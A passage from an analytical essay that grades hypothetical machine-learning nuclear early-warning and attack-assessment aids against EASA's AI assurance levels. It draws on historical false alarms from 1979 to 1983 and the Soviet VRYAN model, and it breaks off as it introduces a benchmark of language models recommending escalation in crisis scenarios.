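| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin | AL 5, SWAL 4 | Yes |

EASA would accept machine learning at airborne level C but not at ground levels AL 3 or SWAL 2, even though the three share a column. The ground limits are arguably the closer comparison for nuclear warning, since a warning center is a ground facility where people watch sensor displays and report to others, much as air traffic controllers do.

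EASA attributes the ceiling to limited experience and the lack of accepted methods for meeting some of the more challenging objectives. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, describe one difficulty. Testers of conventional software measure how much of the program their tests have exercised. Every input to a neural network exercises all its neurons to some degree, so a single test case can produce 100% coverage while revealing very little.

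Objective LM-04 calls for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", meaning a numerical limit on how much worse the model could perform on new data than on the data its developers used. An attack-recognition model would need a bound that held for a real nuclear attack, and nobody has data from one. Developers could use test launches and simulations, but would have to show that these resemble an attack closely enough for the bound to hold.

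EASA says it will revisit the ceiling as it gains experience. A European standards body is developing a machine-learning standard, ED-324, with a target date of December 2026, according to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026). The standard could supply some of the missing methods, but not the operating experience that EASA also wants.

In Chapter D, EASA also doesn't allow the assurance level to be reduced for items inside a machine-learning constituent, so a developer can't divide a level B constituent into pieces and argue that each needs only level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues read this to mean that the learned part must meet the full rigour of its assigned level, however small a part of the larger system it is.

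Bezzecchi and colleagues also report that EASA will at first accept only offline supervised learning, in which developers train the model on labelled examples before anyone uses it. Issue 02 does contain an objective for unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data. That objective, DM-02-UL, requires the applicant to check the labels in the test data. By their account, EASA would not yet accept an unsupervised model for attack warning, though such a model would be attractive because it could flag anything unusual without needing examples of real attacks.

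### Newer drafts and the net safety benefit

EASA's November 2025 proposal, NPA 2025-07, appears to keep the exclusion at the top. The exclusions listed in *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary from the drone-compliance site 120magl, include systems whose failure could be catastrophic, systems that keep learning in service, and hybrid AI with a high safety impact.

120magl's summary gives the draft's assurance levels as AL 2 to AL 6. If those numbers mean the same as in Issue 02, the draft would allow machine learning at AL 2 and AL 3, where Issue 02 excludes it for ground systems. But the grid in Issue 02 stops at AL 5, so the two sets of levels may not match, and the summary is weak evidence for a change in the middle of the scale. The summary agrees with Issue 02 on catastrophic failures.

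Under proposed Issue 03, a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could have its required assurance level reduced by one, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the draft's opening chapters. Certification has traditionally considered the harm a system could do when it fails, not the accidents it might prevent. A dedicated EASA board would judge each claim of a safety benefit. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or take a system below a set minimum.

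The proposed credit could not be applied to a nuclear warning model if the model's failure could contribute to nuclear use. That failure condition would surely count among the most catastrophic, so the bar on reductions would apply. The idea still has some appeal. If a model produced fewer false alarms than the existing software and detected real launches sooner, keeping the older software because the model had less certification evidence might leave everyone at greater risk.

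The benefit would also be hard to demonstrate. According to the essay, Proposed Issue 03 allows "shadow operations", in which a system runs to gather real-world data. A warning model could run this way beside the existing software during every space launch and missile test, and analysts could count its errors. They would learn a good deal about false alarms and missed launches in peacetime, but much less about errors when an enemy was attacking the sensors or trying to deceive them.

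### Severity excludes a nuclear aid before authority does

EASA's ceiling applies to a nuclear decision aid only by analogy. A Level 1A aid might use machine learning to analyse infrared images and display an estimate of whether someone has launched a missile. If a wrong estimate could contribute to a nuclear launch, the failure would belong at the top of the severity scale, where the loss of a single airliner already counts as catastrophic. The aid would then need level A or its ground equivalent, and EASA does not yet accept machine learning at that level.

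The result is the same at 1B, 2A or 2B. Removing a recommendation from the display might lower the aid's AI level and avoid some of the human-factors objectives, but a wrong estimate could still do as much harm. Promising that a person will make the final decision would not lift the ceiling, because the ceiling is based on severity, not authority. An applicant with this aid would fail on severity whether the aid was 1A or 1B.

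The severity scale also stops far short of nuclear war. Regulators chose the rate of one failure in a billion hours with the loss of one aircraft in mind. For a warning system that runs continuously, about 8,800 hours a year, that is roughly one failure in 114,000 years. Regulators might well want a lower rate for a failure that could kill millions, but aviation has no level above A.

The exclusion in Issue 02 covers only machine learning. Manufacturers already build conventional software to level A for flight controls, at great expense, and a warning program made entirely of hand-written rules could in principle meet the same standard. The comparison therefore gives a defence ministry a reason to keep learned components out of the most critical functions for now, but it does not show that the conventional software already in those functions is adequate.

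"Could contribute" may be too broad a test for level A. A clock, a telephone line or a weather report could contribute to a mistaken launch in some chain of events, and an assessor who put them all at level A would have no use for the other levels. A narrower test is to consider what would happen if the component's output were wrong and everything else worked as intended. If the next person to handle the output would catch the error, the component probably doesn't need level A, so the case for excluding a decision aid depends on the steps that follow it.

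### Whether independent checks lower the severity

A wrong estimate from one aid does not by itself cause a launch, because radar crews, senior officers and the president all come later in the decision chain. A failure they would reliably catch is less severe than one nobody would catch. Aviation regulators accept this reasoning, within limits.

ARP4754A, a standard that manufacturers use to develop complex aircraft systems, allows lower assurance levels when a catastrophe would require two independent parts to fail. The developer can build one part to level A and the other to level C, or both to level B, as long as neither part's failure alone would require a higher level. Under the first option, a machine-learning part could be built to level C, which is within EASA's limit for airborne systems. If AL 3 is the ground-system equivalent of level C, the same part would exceed EASA's limit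 for ground systems.

A developer could make a reasonable case for an infrared model at level C, backed by an independent radar system at level A. EASA bans reducing the levels of items inside a machine-learning constituent, but that doesn't obviously prevent a developer from setting a lower level for the constituent as a whole.

Recommended Cruise Level gives the reply some practical support. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that it received level D because it only makes recommendations and the pilot is always in the loop. Its failures were therefore low in severity partly because the pilot kept the decision, which may be why EASA calls the two scales only "rather" independent. But a pilot who gets a poor altitude suggestion usually has time to compare it with the flight plan and can ignore it with little consequence. A commander with a missile warning has a few minutes, and ignoring a real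 attack could be disastrous.

An independent check stopped a false alarm in June 1980, when a faulty chip in communications equipment at NORAD made displays elsewhere show incoming missiles. Strategic Air Command ordered bomber crews to start their engines. Duty officers then checked the warning sensors, which had detected no attack, and stood the forces down. The chip had no decision-making authority, but its failure still led to the order to start engines. The check worked because officers could reach sensor data that had not passed through the faulty equipment.

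A model that analyses only infrared images could leave the same kind of check in place, provided that a separate radar system reported to the same officers. If the model instead merged infrared and radar data into one estimate, an error could affect the only summary that everyone in the conference received. Senior officers would still have to agree before anything happened, but their agreement would add little protection against an error if they all relied on that estimate. An assessor would then have much less reason to lower the model's assurance level.

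EASA made a similar distinction in its September 2026 conference paper. It proposed that AI-based tools used by approved organisations may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. If people use an output for safety-related work without this verification, EASA would want the tool qualified with a rigour that matches the risk. An inspector may have time to check these tools' outputs, but in attack warning, a ten-minute check may come too late.

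Issue 02 also provides for an independent backup. Under SRM-01, the applicant considers whether the evidence on learning and explainability leaves too much residual risk. If it does, SRM-02 calls for further protection, such as a monitor that can disable the AI-based system and switch to a traditional one. EASA allows this protection to make up for partial coverage of the learning and explainability objectives, but not for gaps in the safety assessment. A defence ministry could keep its conventional warning software running as the backup, but it would still have to show how severe a failure of the combined system could be.

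Requiring infrared and radar systems to agree before officers may report an attack reduces false alarms, but a failure in either system could then delay or suppress a real warning. If either system is enough, false alarms become more likely. The safety assessment would have to grade the false warning and the missed attack separately, because a radar check that justified a lower level for the false warning could leave the missed attack as severe as before.

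## Early warning aids on the scale

An early warning aid uses readings from infrared satellites and radars to report possible missile launches. Very little of this work involves choosing a course of action, so most such aids fall at Level 1A or below under EASA's definitions, even if they strongly influence what a warning officer believes.

### From a hot spot to an alert

Satellites and radars still divide the work much as they did when *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) described the American system. Computers compare each infrared detection with signatures from earlier launches. Once a radar is tracking the missile, computers estimate where it could land, and a message goes to the command posts. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981), a report by Congress's auditors, uses the term "threat fan" for the range of possible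 impact points.

Errors have occurred at every step.

| Step | Output | A real error |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A bright infrared source or a radar return | 26 September 1983: a Soviet satellite picked up sunlight, probably reflected from high clouds |
| Classification | A label, such as "submarine-launched missile" | 3 October 1979: a radar in Oregon registered a falling rocket body as a missile |
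| Track and impact area | A path and a threat fan | 15 March 1980: the fan for one of four Soviet training missiles appeared to reach the United States |
| Alert | A message giving the type and number of missiles | June 1980: a faulty chip changed some of the zeros in the message to twos |

In the March 1980 case, the detection and the label were both correct because the Soviet Union had launched missiles from a submarine. An aid that only distinguished missiles from other objects would not have prevented that alarm.

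### What computers do now and what the Pentagon wants next

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes existing American warning systems as semi-automated. Computers detect and track possible launches, while people interpret the results and assess the threat.

The US Space Force is replacing the ground software that processes its infrared data with FORGE. Space Operations Command announced that one of its squadrons had accepted FORGE's data-processing software on 23 September 2025, and described it as faster, more accurate and more automated. In *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, written for the office that develops FORGE, Sodders reported that the system would support the squadron responsible for round-the-clock national warning by early 2027. Officers told her that FORGE would centralize data processing that separate programs used to handle. They also expect to feed it data from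 ground radars, so that operators can match a satellite detection to a radar track. Neither account mentions machine learning, so FORGE may automate a good deal that Issue 02 would not grade.

The clearest recent request for AI comes from the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that looks to industry for new technology. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reported that the unit wanted software to combine satellite imagery, radar, live video and classified intelligence into "confidence-scored alerts" within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. Bids were due on 24 September 2026. Peck discusses the project mainly as an aid to missile defence, where operators have to decide quickly which interceptors to fire, so the request is evidence of what the Pentagon wants, not evidence that AI is being used in nuclear warning.

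The office wants the alerts to suit an analyst who handles each one, a person who supervises the process, or a fully automated workflow. EASA grades a system at its full capability, so it would grade a product that supported all three by the automated workflow, even if every warning center that bought it kept an analyst in place.

Agahi reports on a narrower project, closer to nuclear warning, in which Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The software would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. She also describes proposals to compare a suspected launch with known infrared signatures and to spot faulty sensors from unusual readings. Computers already compared signatures in 1980, so the new part would be a model that learns the comparison from data.

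### Three versions of one aid

Suppose a defence ministry adds a trained model to this chain. EASA's procedure starts by identifying the end user and the high-level task. Here the end user is a warning officer, and the task is roughly to report whether a detected event is a missile launch that threatens the country. The three grades below come from applying EASA's definitions to imagined systems.

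#### A filter with no direct user

The first version of the aid deletes tracks that are unlikely to be missiles and passes the rest to another program. Nobody operates it or looks at its output directly. It acquires and analyses information, so it fits EASA's September 2026 description of Level 0 if the assessor reads "no link to decision-making" loosely.

On a strict reading, the filter fails that condition, because an officer can't report a launch that the software has deleted. An assessor unsure which reading to use would have to assume the higher level, 1A. Under Issue 02, which has no Level 0, an assessor would probably treat the filter and the officer's display as one system and grade the pair 1A.

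Taken alone, each deletion looks like a non-supervised automatic decision, which would be Level 3B, but EASA's ban on splitting a system into small functions rules out that grade. The ban makes sense for a speech recogniser, whose mistakes appear on a screen where the pilot can correct them. It also keeps the filter from a high grade, even though the officer never sees the filter's mistakes.

#### A classifier that labels events

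The second version keeps every track and gives each one a label and a score, such as "submarine-launched missile, 0.93". It also draws the threat fan and sounds an alert when the score passes a set value. The officer, who can open the underlying sensor data, decides what to report.

The alert is Level 1A because EASA explicitly includes prediction and the integration of information at that level, and the alert offers no choice between courses of action. Northrop's software could belong at Level 1A or Level 0, depending on whether operators see the tracks it rejects.

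#### A recommendation to declare the warning valid

The third version adds one line to the screen, recommending that the officer report the warning as valid or as false. The officer still chooses between the two, and EASA's radio-frequency example shows that supporting a two-option choice is enough for Level 1B. If the software also transmitted the report once the officer had accepted it, the aid would probably be 2A, because 2A includes systems that automatically carry out a person's decision, whereas 1B leaves that to the end user. EASA keeps its radio-frequency tool at 1B in a similar case, but an assessor in doubt has to assume the higher level. If the software transmitted the report unless the officer stopped it within thirty seconds, it would be making the decision itself, and the aid would clearly be at least 2A.

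The distinction between 1A and 1B may matter less here than how the classifier's output is worded. NORAD sends a confidence assessment with its warnings. If the classifier also gave its score in those terms, such as "high confidence", an officer with three minutes could copy it into the report. A ministry that wanted the 1A grade could then delete the recommendation and keep almost all of its effect. The 1B version might even be safer if it showed the evidence for and against its recommendation, because the officer would have something to disagree with.

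### The alert threshold

All three versions need a threshold score above which the software keeps a track, sounds an alert or recommends a report. Lowering the threshold gives officers more false alerts, while raising it causes them to miss more launches. Hart and Goldwater called this balance a "continuing problem" for a system that has to be sensitive without giving its users too many irrelevant detections.

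Setting the threshold is partly a military judgement. The Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, an analysis of American warning instructions, describes a doctrine for regional commands that accepts the risk of false warnings to gain more time to alert forces. The warning officer on duty works with a threshold set long before any particular launch.

EASA treats the threshold as part of information analysis, so the AI level would stay the same even if engineers raised the threshold until the software suppressed warnings of half of all real launches. The safety assessment should catch such a bad setting, but that is a matter for the assurance level. The officer would still have full authority, but when the software suppressed a warning, he wouldn't know there was anything to decide.

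Records from 1979 and 1980 show roughly how much sorting people used to do themselves. In 1979, duty officers held 1,544 routine missile display conferences, the lowest of the three stages of warning conference, and another 78 to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 and 69, bringing the average over the 18 months to about seven conferences a day. In 1979 and 1980, only four events led to a threat assessment conference, the next stage up, and no event had ever led to a missile attack conference.

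A good filter could have spared the officers many of those calls, but the calls gave them regular practice with ambiguous data and left a record of what they had dismissed. If a model dismisses tracks instead, the ministry would need to keep them and have someone review them.

There is also a serious case for fewer alerts. After three false alarms in two weeks in 1980, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause people to ignore a real one.

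#### What an alert is worth

Attacks are so rare that even an accurate aid will produce mostly false alerts. The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not describe any real system.

Suppose the aid examines 1,000 events a year, and one event in a million is a real attack. The aid alerts on 99% of real attacks and, by mistake, on 0.1% of harmless events. In a million events there would be one attack, which produces 0.99 alerts on average, and about 1,000 false alerts. The chance that any given alert is real is therefore:

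0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 1,000) ≈ 0.001, or about one in a thousand.

The warning center would get roughly one false alert a year. An officer who knew only that the aid correctly classified 99.9% of harmless events could easily conclude that an alert was 99.9% likely to be real, which is wrong by a factor of about a thousand. Buyers of "confidence-scored alerts" need to know whether the score is the aid's accuracy on harmless events or the probability that an alert is real.

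Now suppose the engineers raise the threshold, so that false alerts fall to 0.01% of harmless events but the aid catches only 90% of attacks. An alert would then have about one chance in 110 of being real. The center would get a false alert about once in ten years, so many officers would never have handled one. The aid would be Level 1A at both thresholds.

A second sensor helps far more. If an independent radar had the original error rates and officers acted only when both systems raised an alert, a million events would produce about one false alert and 0.98 real ones. An alert would be about as likely to be real as false, but the pair would miss about 2% of attacks instead of 1%. The calculation assumes that the two systems make unrelated mistakes.

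The chance that an alert is real also depends on the political situation. In a crisis that made an attack a thousand times more likely, an alert from the first sensor alone would have about an even chance of being real, although the aid itself had not changed. Agahi argues that an AI system may detect a launch well but still lack the political and military context needed to judge whether it is a threat.

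The example treats an attack as a single event. A large real attack would produce hundreds of detections at once, so officers reasonably give more weight to a large count. That helps them dismiss a stray reading, but it helps less when a fault produces a large count.

A better model could reduce both kinds of error, whereas moving the threshold reduces one by increasing the other. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes this as one of the main arguments made by optimists about automation in nuclear systems. It is a good argument if the improvement carries over to real attacks. The pessimists it describes cite earlier false alarms in nuclear warning and failures of automated systems elsewhere.

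### Four false alarms

As far as anyone has reported, the equipment involved in the alarms below ran conventional programs, so Issue 02's levels would not apply to it. The levels given here are based only on its function.

#### 9 November 1979

Data simulating a mass Soviet attack got into NORAD's live warning computers. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, records that the false attack appeared at the same time on screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board.

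Within minutes, officers looked at the raw satellite data, checked with the early-warning radars and found no sign of an attack, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* puts the length of the alarm at six minutes.

Press reports at the time blamed a staff member for loading the wrong tape. But NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that months of tests had failed to reproduce the fault, and he left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both. The Air Force moved software testing to a separate site, at a cost of $16 million.

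The best-known story about this alarm may be about a different one. Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later became defense secretary, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, got a call at three in the morning reporting 250 missiles and then a second reporting 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning the president when he learned that other warning systems had detected nothing. The Archive dates the story to November 1979, but Gates heard it second-hand, and the time of the call fits the alarm of 3 June 1980 at least as well.

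The warning displays would be Level 1A because they showed what looked like detected missiles and recommended nothing. Even so, fighters took off in response to what the displays showed.

#### 3 and 6 June 1980

NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending them messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. When a chip failed, some of the zeros became twos.

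The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's memo to Carter, gives a timeline of the false alarm on 3 June. Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles and soon afterwards 200. Within two minutes, the command ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. Six minutes after the first false reading, the display showed 2,020 missiles. After twelve minutes, the Pentagon's screen showed 200, and shortly afterwards 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed.

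NORAD's screen showed none of this, because its data took a different route. When Strategic Air Command telephoned, NORAD's crew replied that they had no sign of any launch. Hart and Goldwater report that officers concluded within minutes that the warning was false, because the sensors had detected nothing, the supposed attack followed no logical pattern, and the command posts were receiving different numbers. It still took 32 minutes to close the threat assessment conference. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had already confirmed there was no threat.

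Three days later, NORAD ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and it recurred. Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles while the Pentagon's showed six. Bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the displays, and the alert ended 17 minutes after the first false reading. After 3 June, programmers had installed a change meant to detect the error, but it did not detect it immediately.

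The failed equipment only put finished results into message form. It had no direct user and made no judgement about missiles, so it would be Level 0 at most, and the screens that displayed its messages would be Level 1A. The duty officer at Strategic Air Command alerted the bombers because his instructions required him to do so upon any indication of attack. He formally kept full authority, but the procedure left him little to decide. The command later told duty officers that, under most conditions, they should first compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds. This removed much of the faulty equipment's influence without changing its level.

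Officers in November 1979 probably lacked two of the clues from June 1980. The simulated attack was designed to look real and appeared on several command posts' screens at once, so officers could rely on little except the sensors. Central processing like that planned for FORGE could remove the same clues, because every command post might receive the same mistaken picture. Central processing therefore makes a direct feed from the sensors more valuable, even if officers seldom look at it.

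Official judgements of these alarms differ in tone. Senators Hart and Goldwater wrote that the country had in no way been close to unleashing nuclear war. GAO (1985) later testified that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be true, since starting a bomber's engines falls far short of ordering an attack. The senators worried instead about whether the same crews would have recognised a real attack if stray data had arrived just before it.

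#### 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight, a Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker south of Moscow whose staff validated such warnings. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) worked out that the satellite, the sun and an American missile field in Montana were in line at that moment. High clouds could have reflected sunlight into the infrared sensor. They present this as a reconstruction, not an established cause.

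Petrov had no second sensor to consult in time. Soviet radars could give perhaps fifteen minutes' warning of an attack and the satellites perhaps thirty, so radar confirmation would have come about fifteen minutes after the first alarm. Forden and colleagues do not say how long he took to decide. He relied on his belief that the United States would start a war with a massive strike rather than five missiles. This belief led him to the right conclusion that night, but it would also have led him to dismiss a small but real attack.

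Forden and colleagues write that Petrov then took no action, while other accounts have him telephoning his superiors to report a false alarm. It is also unclear how much depended on him. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) states that the incident nearly led to nuclear war and that the Soviet Union would almost certainly have retaliated against a launch. But several command centers stood between Petrov's bunker and any decision to fire, and there is good reason to think that Soviet plans called for waiting until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. On that view, Petrov's report was brave and correct, but the alarm would probably have ended without a launch even if he had got it wrong.

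If the computer classified the signals and left Petrov to decide what to pass on, its function was Level 1A. Forden and colleagues think it possible that the warnings also went to the General Staff automatically. In that case, the system sent the alarm before Petrov had validated it, and he could only contradict it afterwards. An assessor would then have to consider Level 2A or higher, even though the satellite, software and five false launches were the same.

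## Attack assessment aids on the scale

Attack assessment turns a warning report into a judgement about the attack, including how sure the assessors are. An aid can supply most of that judgement and still be Level 1A under EASA's definitions, because describing an attack counts as analysis, not as deciding how to respond. However, nuclear doctrine sometimes ties the response closely to that description.

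### How the judgement reaches the president

Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, goes through American rules for this step that date from 2011 and that newer ones may have replaced. A crew at the warning center correlates the sensor reports, works out the characteristics of the attack and passes its findings to NORAD's commander, who assesses attacks on North America. The head of US Strategic Command assesses attacks on American spacecraft and steps in for any commander who can't make an assessment. NORAD's commander gives the official assessment to both the president and the Canadian prime minister, according to DeGering (2016), in *What is NORAD's Role in Military Cyber Attack Warning?*

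The table sets out, in simplified form, why each part of the assessment matters to the response.

| Question | Main evidence | What depends on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is it real? | Agreement between satellites and radars; whether the pattern makes military sense | Whether anyone calls the president |
| Who launched it? | Launch point; intelligence on submarine movements | Which country a response would hit |
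| How many weapons? | Number of separate tracks | Whether it looks like an accident, a limited strike or an attempt to disarm |
| At what targets? | Predicted impact areas | Whether waiting would cost the president missiles or command posts |
| With what confidence? | Quality and agreement of the sources | How long leaders feel able to wait |

A timeline by Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, outlines how an attack assessment reaches the president. By the fourth minute, warning crews must report no, medium or high confidence in a missile threat to North America. They notify the president only if confidence is medium or high. Between the ninth and tenth minutes, the head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat, the response options and their consequences. The minutes are estimates, but the order matters for grading because the president hears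 the assessment and the options from the same officer in the same briefing.

Assessors can also withhold a judgement. In the Department of Defense's *Air Threat Conference Call September 11 2001 Transcript*, NORAD passes on conflicting reports of a hijacking, adds, "No assessment has been given for this event at this point," and recommends reconvening once the reports agree. An aircraft threat allowed a little more time than a missile would, but designers of an assessment aid would still need to let it return "no assessment."

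The 2011 instruction, by contrast, repeatedly requires "unambiguous" information. Hayes considers it "misleading if not delusional" to build a warning system on the expectation of getting it.

### Three assessment aids

These three aids are hypothetical, like the warning aids. The end user is NORAD's commander, and the high-level task is roughly to assess whether North America is under attack and by what.

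#### A fused picture

The first of these aids combines satellite, radar and intelligence reports into one display showing the number of missiles, their origin and their likely targets. A U.S. Air Force budget document describes an existing system for this purpose, which correlates launch and air surveillance data from certified sources. If a trained model correlated the data, the aid would be Level 1A, like the classifier that labels launches.

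The aid's level would be the same however it handled disagreement between sensors. Suppose the satellites report thirty missiles and the radars report three. The display could show thirty, three, a range, or no assessment, and each would prompt a different conversation among the people on the call. A contractor working to a specification that included the word "unambiguous" would be tempted to show a single number.

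#### A probability that an attack is under way

The second aid summarizes the situation as a single probability, such as 0.93. The case for 1A is straightforward, since a probability describes the world without specifying an action. Officers could respond by alerting bomber crews, moving the president somewhere safer or rechecking the sensors.

The commander has to choose between no, medium and high confidence. If the aid converts 0.93 into "high", it has proposed an entry for him to confirm or change, as EASA's radio-frequency tool does for a pilot. The aid should therefore be classed as 1B whenever it uses the commander's categories. By the same argument, a launch classifier would move up to 1B if it scored events in NORAD's terms.

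An aid that shows only a number, such as 0.93, is harder to classify. It is Level 1A for an analyst writing a daily intelligence summary. But a commander whose instructions define "high" as anything above 0.9 only has to compare the number with that threshold to know what to enter, and EASA's rule for doubtful cases then points to Level 1B.

#### A list of response conditions met

The third aid compares the assessed attack with conditions that planners wrote in advance, then shows which responses those conditions allow. It is 1B because it narrows the courses of action presented to the end user.

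Officers have long done this by hand. Command-center procedures from 1977, in the National Security Archive's collection, list events such as NORAD declaring a threat hostile, with the conference calls and notifications for each. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom 1980) reports that the threat fan of March 1980 led officers to convene a threat assessment conference. Software could have checked that condition instantly. If it had also placed the calls without waiting for an officer, an assessor would have to consider level 2A.

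### When the assessment settles the response

EASA's distinction between levels 1A and 1B works best when the analysis leaves the user a real choice. A storm forecast usually leaves a crew several possible routes, but a nuclear attack assessment may leave much less choice.

Suppose planners see the choice as a bet between two mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *F* the harm of launching on a false alarm and *M* the harm of holding back during a real attack. Launching has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and holding back has an expected harm of *p* × *M*. Launching comes out as the lesser harm when:

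*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If planners judged a mistaken launch to be nine times as bad as a missed attack, the threshold for launching would be a 0.9 probability of attack. For anyone who accepted that threshold, an aid displaying "0.93" would give the same advice as one displaying "launch". The first aid could still reasonably be graded 1A.

No public doctrine states such a number, and many people would refuse to put figures on *F* and *M*. But a rule in words, such as "launch only on high confidence of a large attack", is a threshold too. How much the assessment influences the choice depends on how many responses the doctrine leaves open. If "high confidence, large attack, aimed at missile silos" leads to one option and a countdown, the assessment has more or less determined the choice, whereas it only informs the choice if a dozen genuinely different options remain, including waiting. EASA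 doesn't ask applicants to count the remaining options, although a good concept of operations would contain the information an assessor needs to count them.

The decision-maker can still decline every option. A president can wait, demand another reading or refuse to retaliate until a weapon has exploded. This is full authority under EASA's definition, and it matters a great deal when the assessment overstates the threat.

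The president's power to decide protects much less against an assessment that is wrongly low, because in Global Zero's timeline nobody calls the president after a report of no confidence. The commander is also in a weaker position than the president. He may change the aid's "high" to "medium", but he would have to justify the change to everyone on the call in perhaps a minute.

### The Soviet RYAN programme

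In 1979, the Soviet KGB began using a computer model called VRYAN to try to calculate the danger of an American first strike. The name stood for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The fullest description is in the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's 1990 report, which the National Archives has published with redactions.

According to the Board, the model held 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data, reportedly based on the factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data. The state planning agency supplied classified figures on the budget, the labour force and currency reserves.

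The program set American power at 100 and scored Soviet power against it. KGB experts considered the Soviet Union safe from a first strike at 60 and would have liked 70. By 1984 the score was 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leadership that they couldn't guarantee the country's security. Monthly reports are said to have gone to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee.

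The model's score measured relative power, so a score of 45 did not mean a 45% chance of attack. KGB analysts inferred the risk of attack from the score by assuming that the United States might attack once it had decisive superiority. More accurate data would have made the score more accurate without testing that assumption.

The model's function would be Level 1A on EASA's scale, since it analysed information and offered no options. The Board describes nothing resembling machine learning, so Issue 02 wouldn't cover the model. The 40 mark brings it closer to 1B, because it tied a number to an announcement that leaders could hardly ignore. A partly redacted sentence in the report mentions a pre-emptive Soviet attack within weeks of crossing that mark, but the redaction hides who expected this and why. The Board found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the model.

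#### How collection fed the alarm

The KGB also ran a worldwide effort, usually written RYaN, to collect signs of an impending attack. Later accounts tend to merge it with the model. In *Software Once Led Us to the Precipice of Nuclear War*, Blank (2021) counts 292 indicators reported by spies among the model's 40,000 factors. But the KGB's catalogue of indicators in the University of Maryland's *Project RYaN* collection dates from November 1984, five years after the model came into use.

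In *Forecasting Nuclear War*, Schaefer, Jones and Fischer examine the programme through the files of the Stasi, East Germany's security service. In a telegram of February 1983, Moscow told KGB officers in London to watch blood banks, possible evacuation sites, and the heads of churches and banks. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer there who was secretly working for Britain, described what followed as a vicious circle. Moscow required its officers to report alarming information even if they doubted it, then became alarmed by the reports and asked for more.

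Contrary evidence did not end the circular reasoning. Soviet-bloc agents inside NATO headquarters obtained detailed knowledge of the alliance's crisis arrangements, which NATO had designed to warn of a Soviet-bloc attack. The KGB and the Stasi decided that the same arrangements could also support a NATO attack. A modern aid could develop a similar fault if its alerts determined what analysts collected next, because the new data would no longer be an independent check on those alerts.

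The Stasi reported in 1986 that it could cover 226 of the 292 indicators. Fischer, a former CIA officer, found no sign that either service had ranked the indicators or given them numerical weights, and he thinks the software problems were never solved. This seems inconsistent with the Board's 40,000 weighted items. The Board may be describing a model of national power and Fischer a checklist for spies, but the published documents don't make this clear.

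#### What the programme changed

Historians disagree most about how much influence the model had. The Board called its effect on Politburo thinking "not clear", though it suspected that leaders trained as engineers would have found a numerical answer persuasive. It also quotes a 1988 American intelligence estimate that the model's results had possibly added to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters. A CIA history on the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's website traces the Soviet war scare to early 1981, when a KGB computer estimate indicated that the Soviet Union was in effect losing. Fischer, who wrote that history, has since admitted that the stark tone of the KGB cables had mesmerised him.

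RYaN is often said to have led Moscow to mistake Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed nuclear release, for cover for a real attack. Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), argues that RYaN was still a "fledgling research and development project" at the time and that the evidence for a near-war comes mostly from Gordievsky's recollections. He quotes Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, telling his East German counterpart in July 1981 that the Americans were preparing for war but not willing to start one. Colom Piella (2024), in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, also works from Stasi reports and thinks the central role usually given to RYaN is "probably wrong". The National Security Archive (2018) rejects the idea that 1983 was a "non crisis" and thinks it showed the hair-trigger mindset of the arms race.

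Miles's argument about Able Archer is the stronger one, because the Stasi files show that officials were still working out how to run RYaN in 1984. His argument applies mainly to the collection programme and less to the older power model, whose monthly reports could have influenced Soviet thinking without bringing anyone close to an attack.

### Language models in nuclear crises

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent experiment. The team, from a Washington think tank and the data company Scale AI, had international relations experts write 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crisis escalation. The team varied the country and the wording to make 9,514 prompts and gave each one five times to eight language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. In the escalation scenarios, the model had to recommend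 one of five actions, from no escalation to using nuclear weapons.

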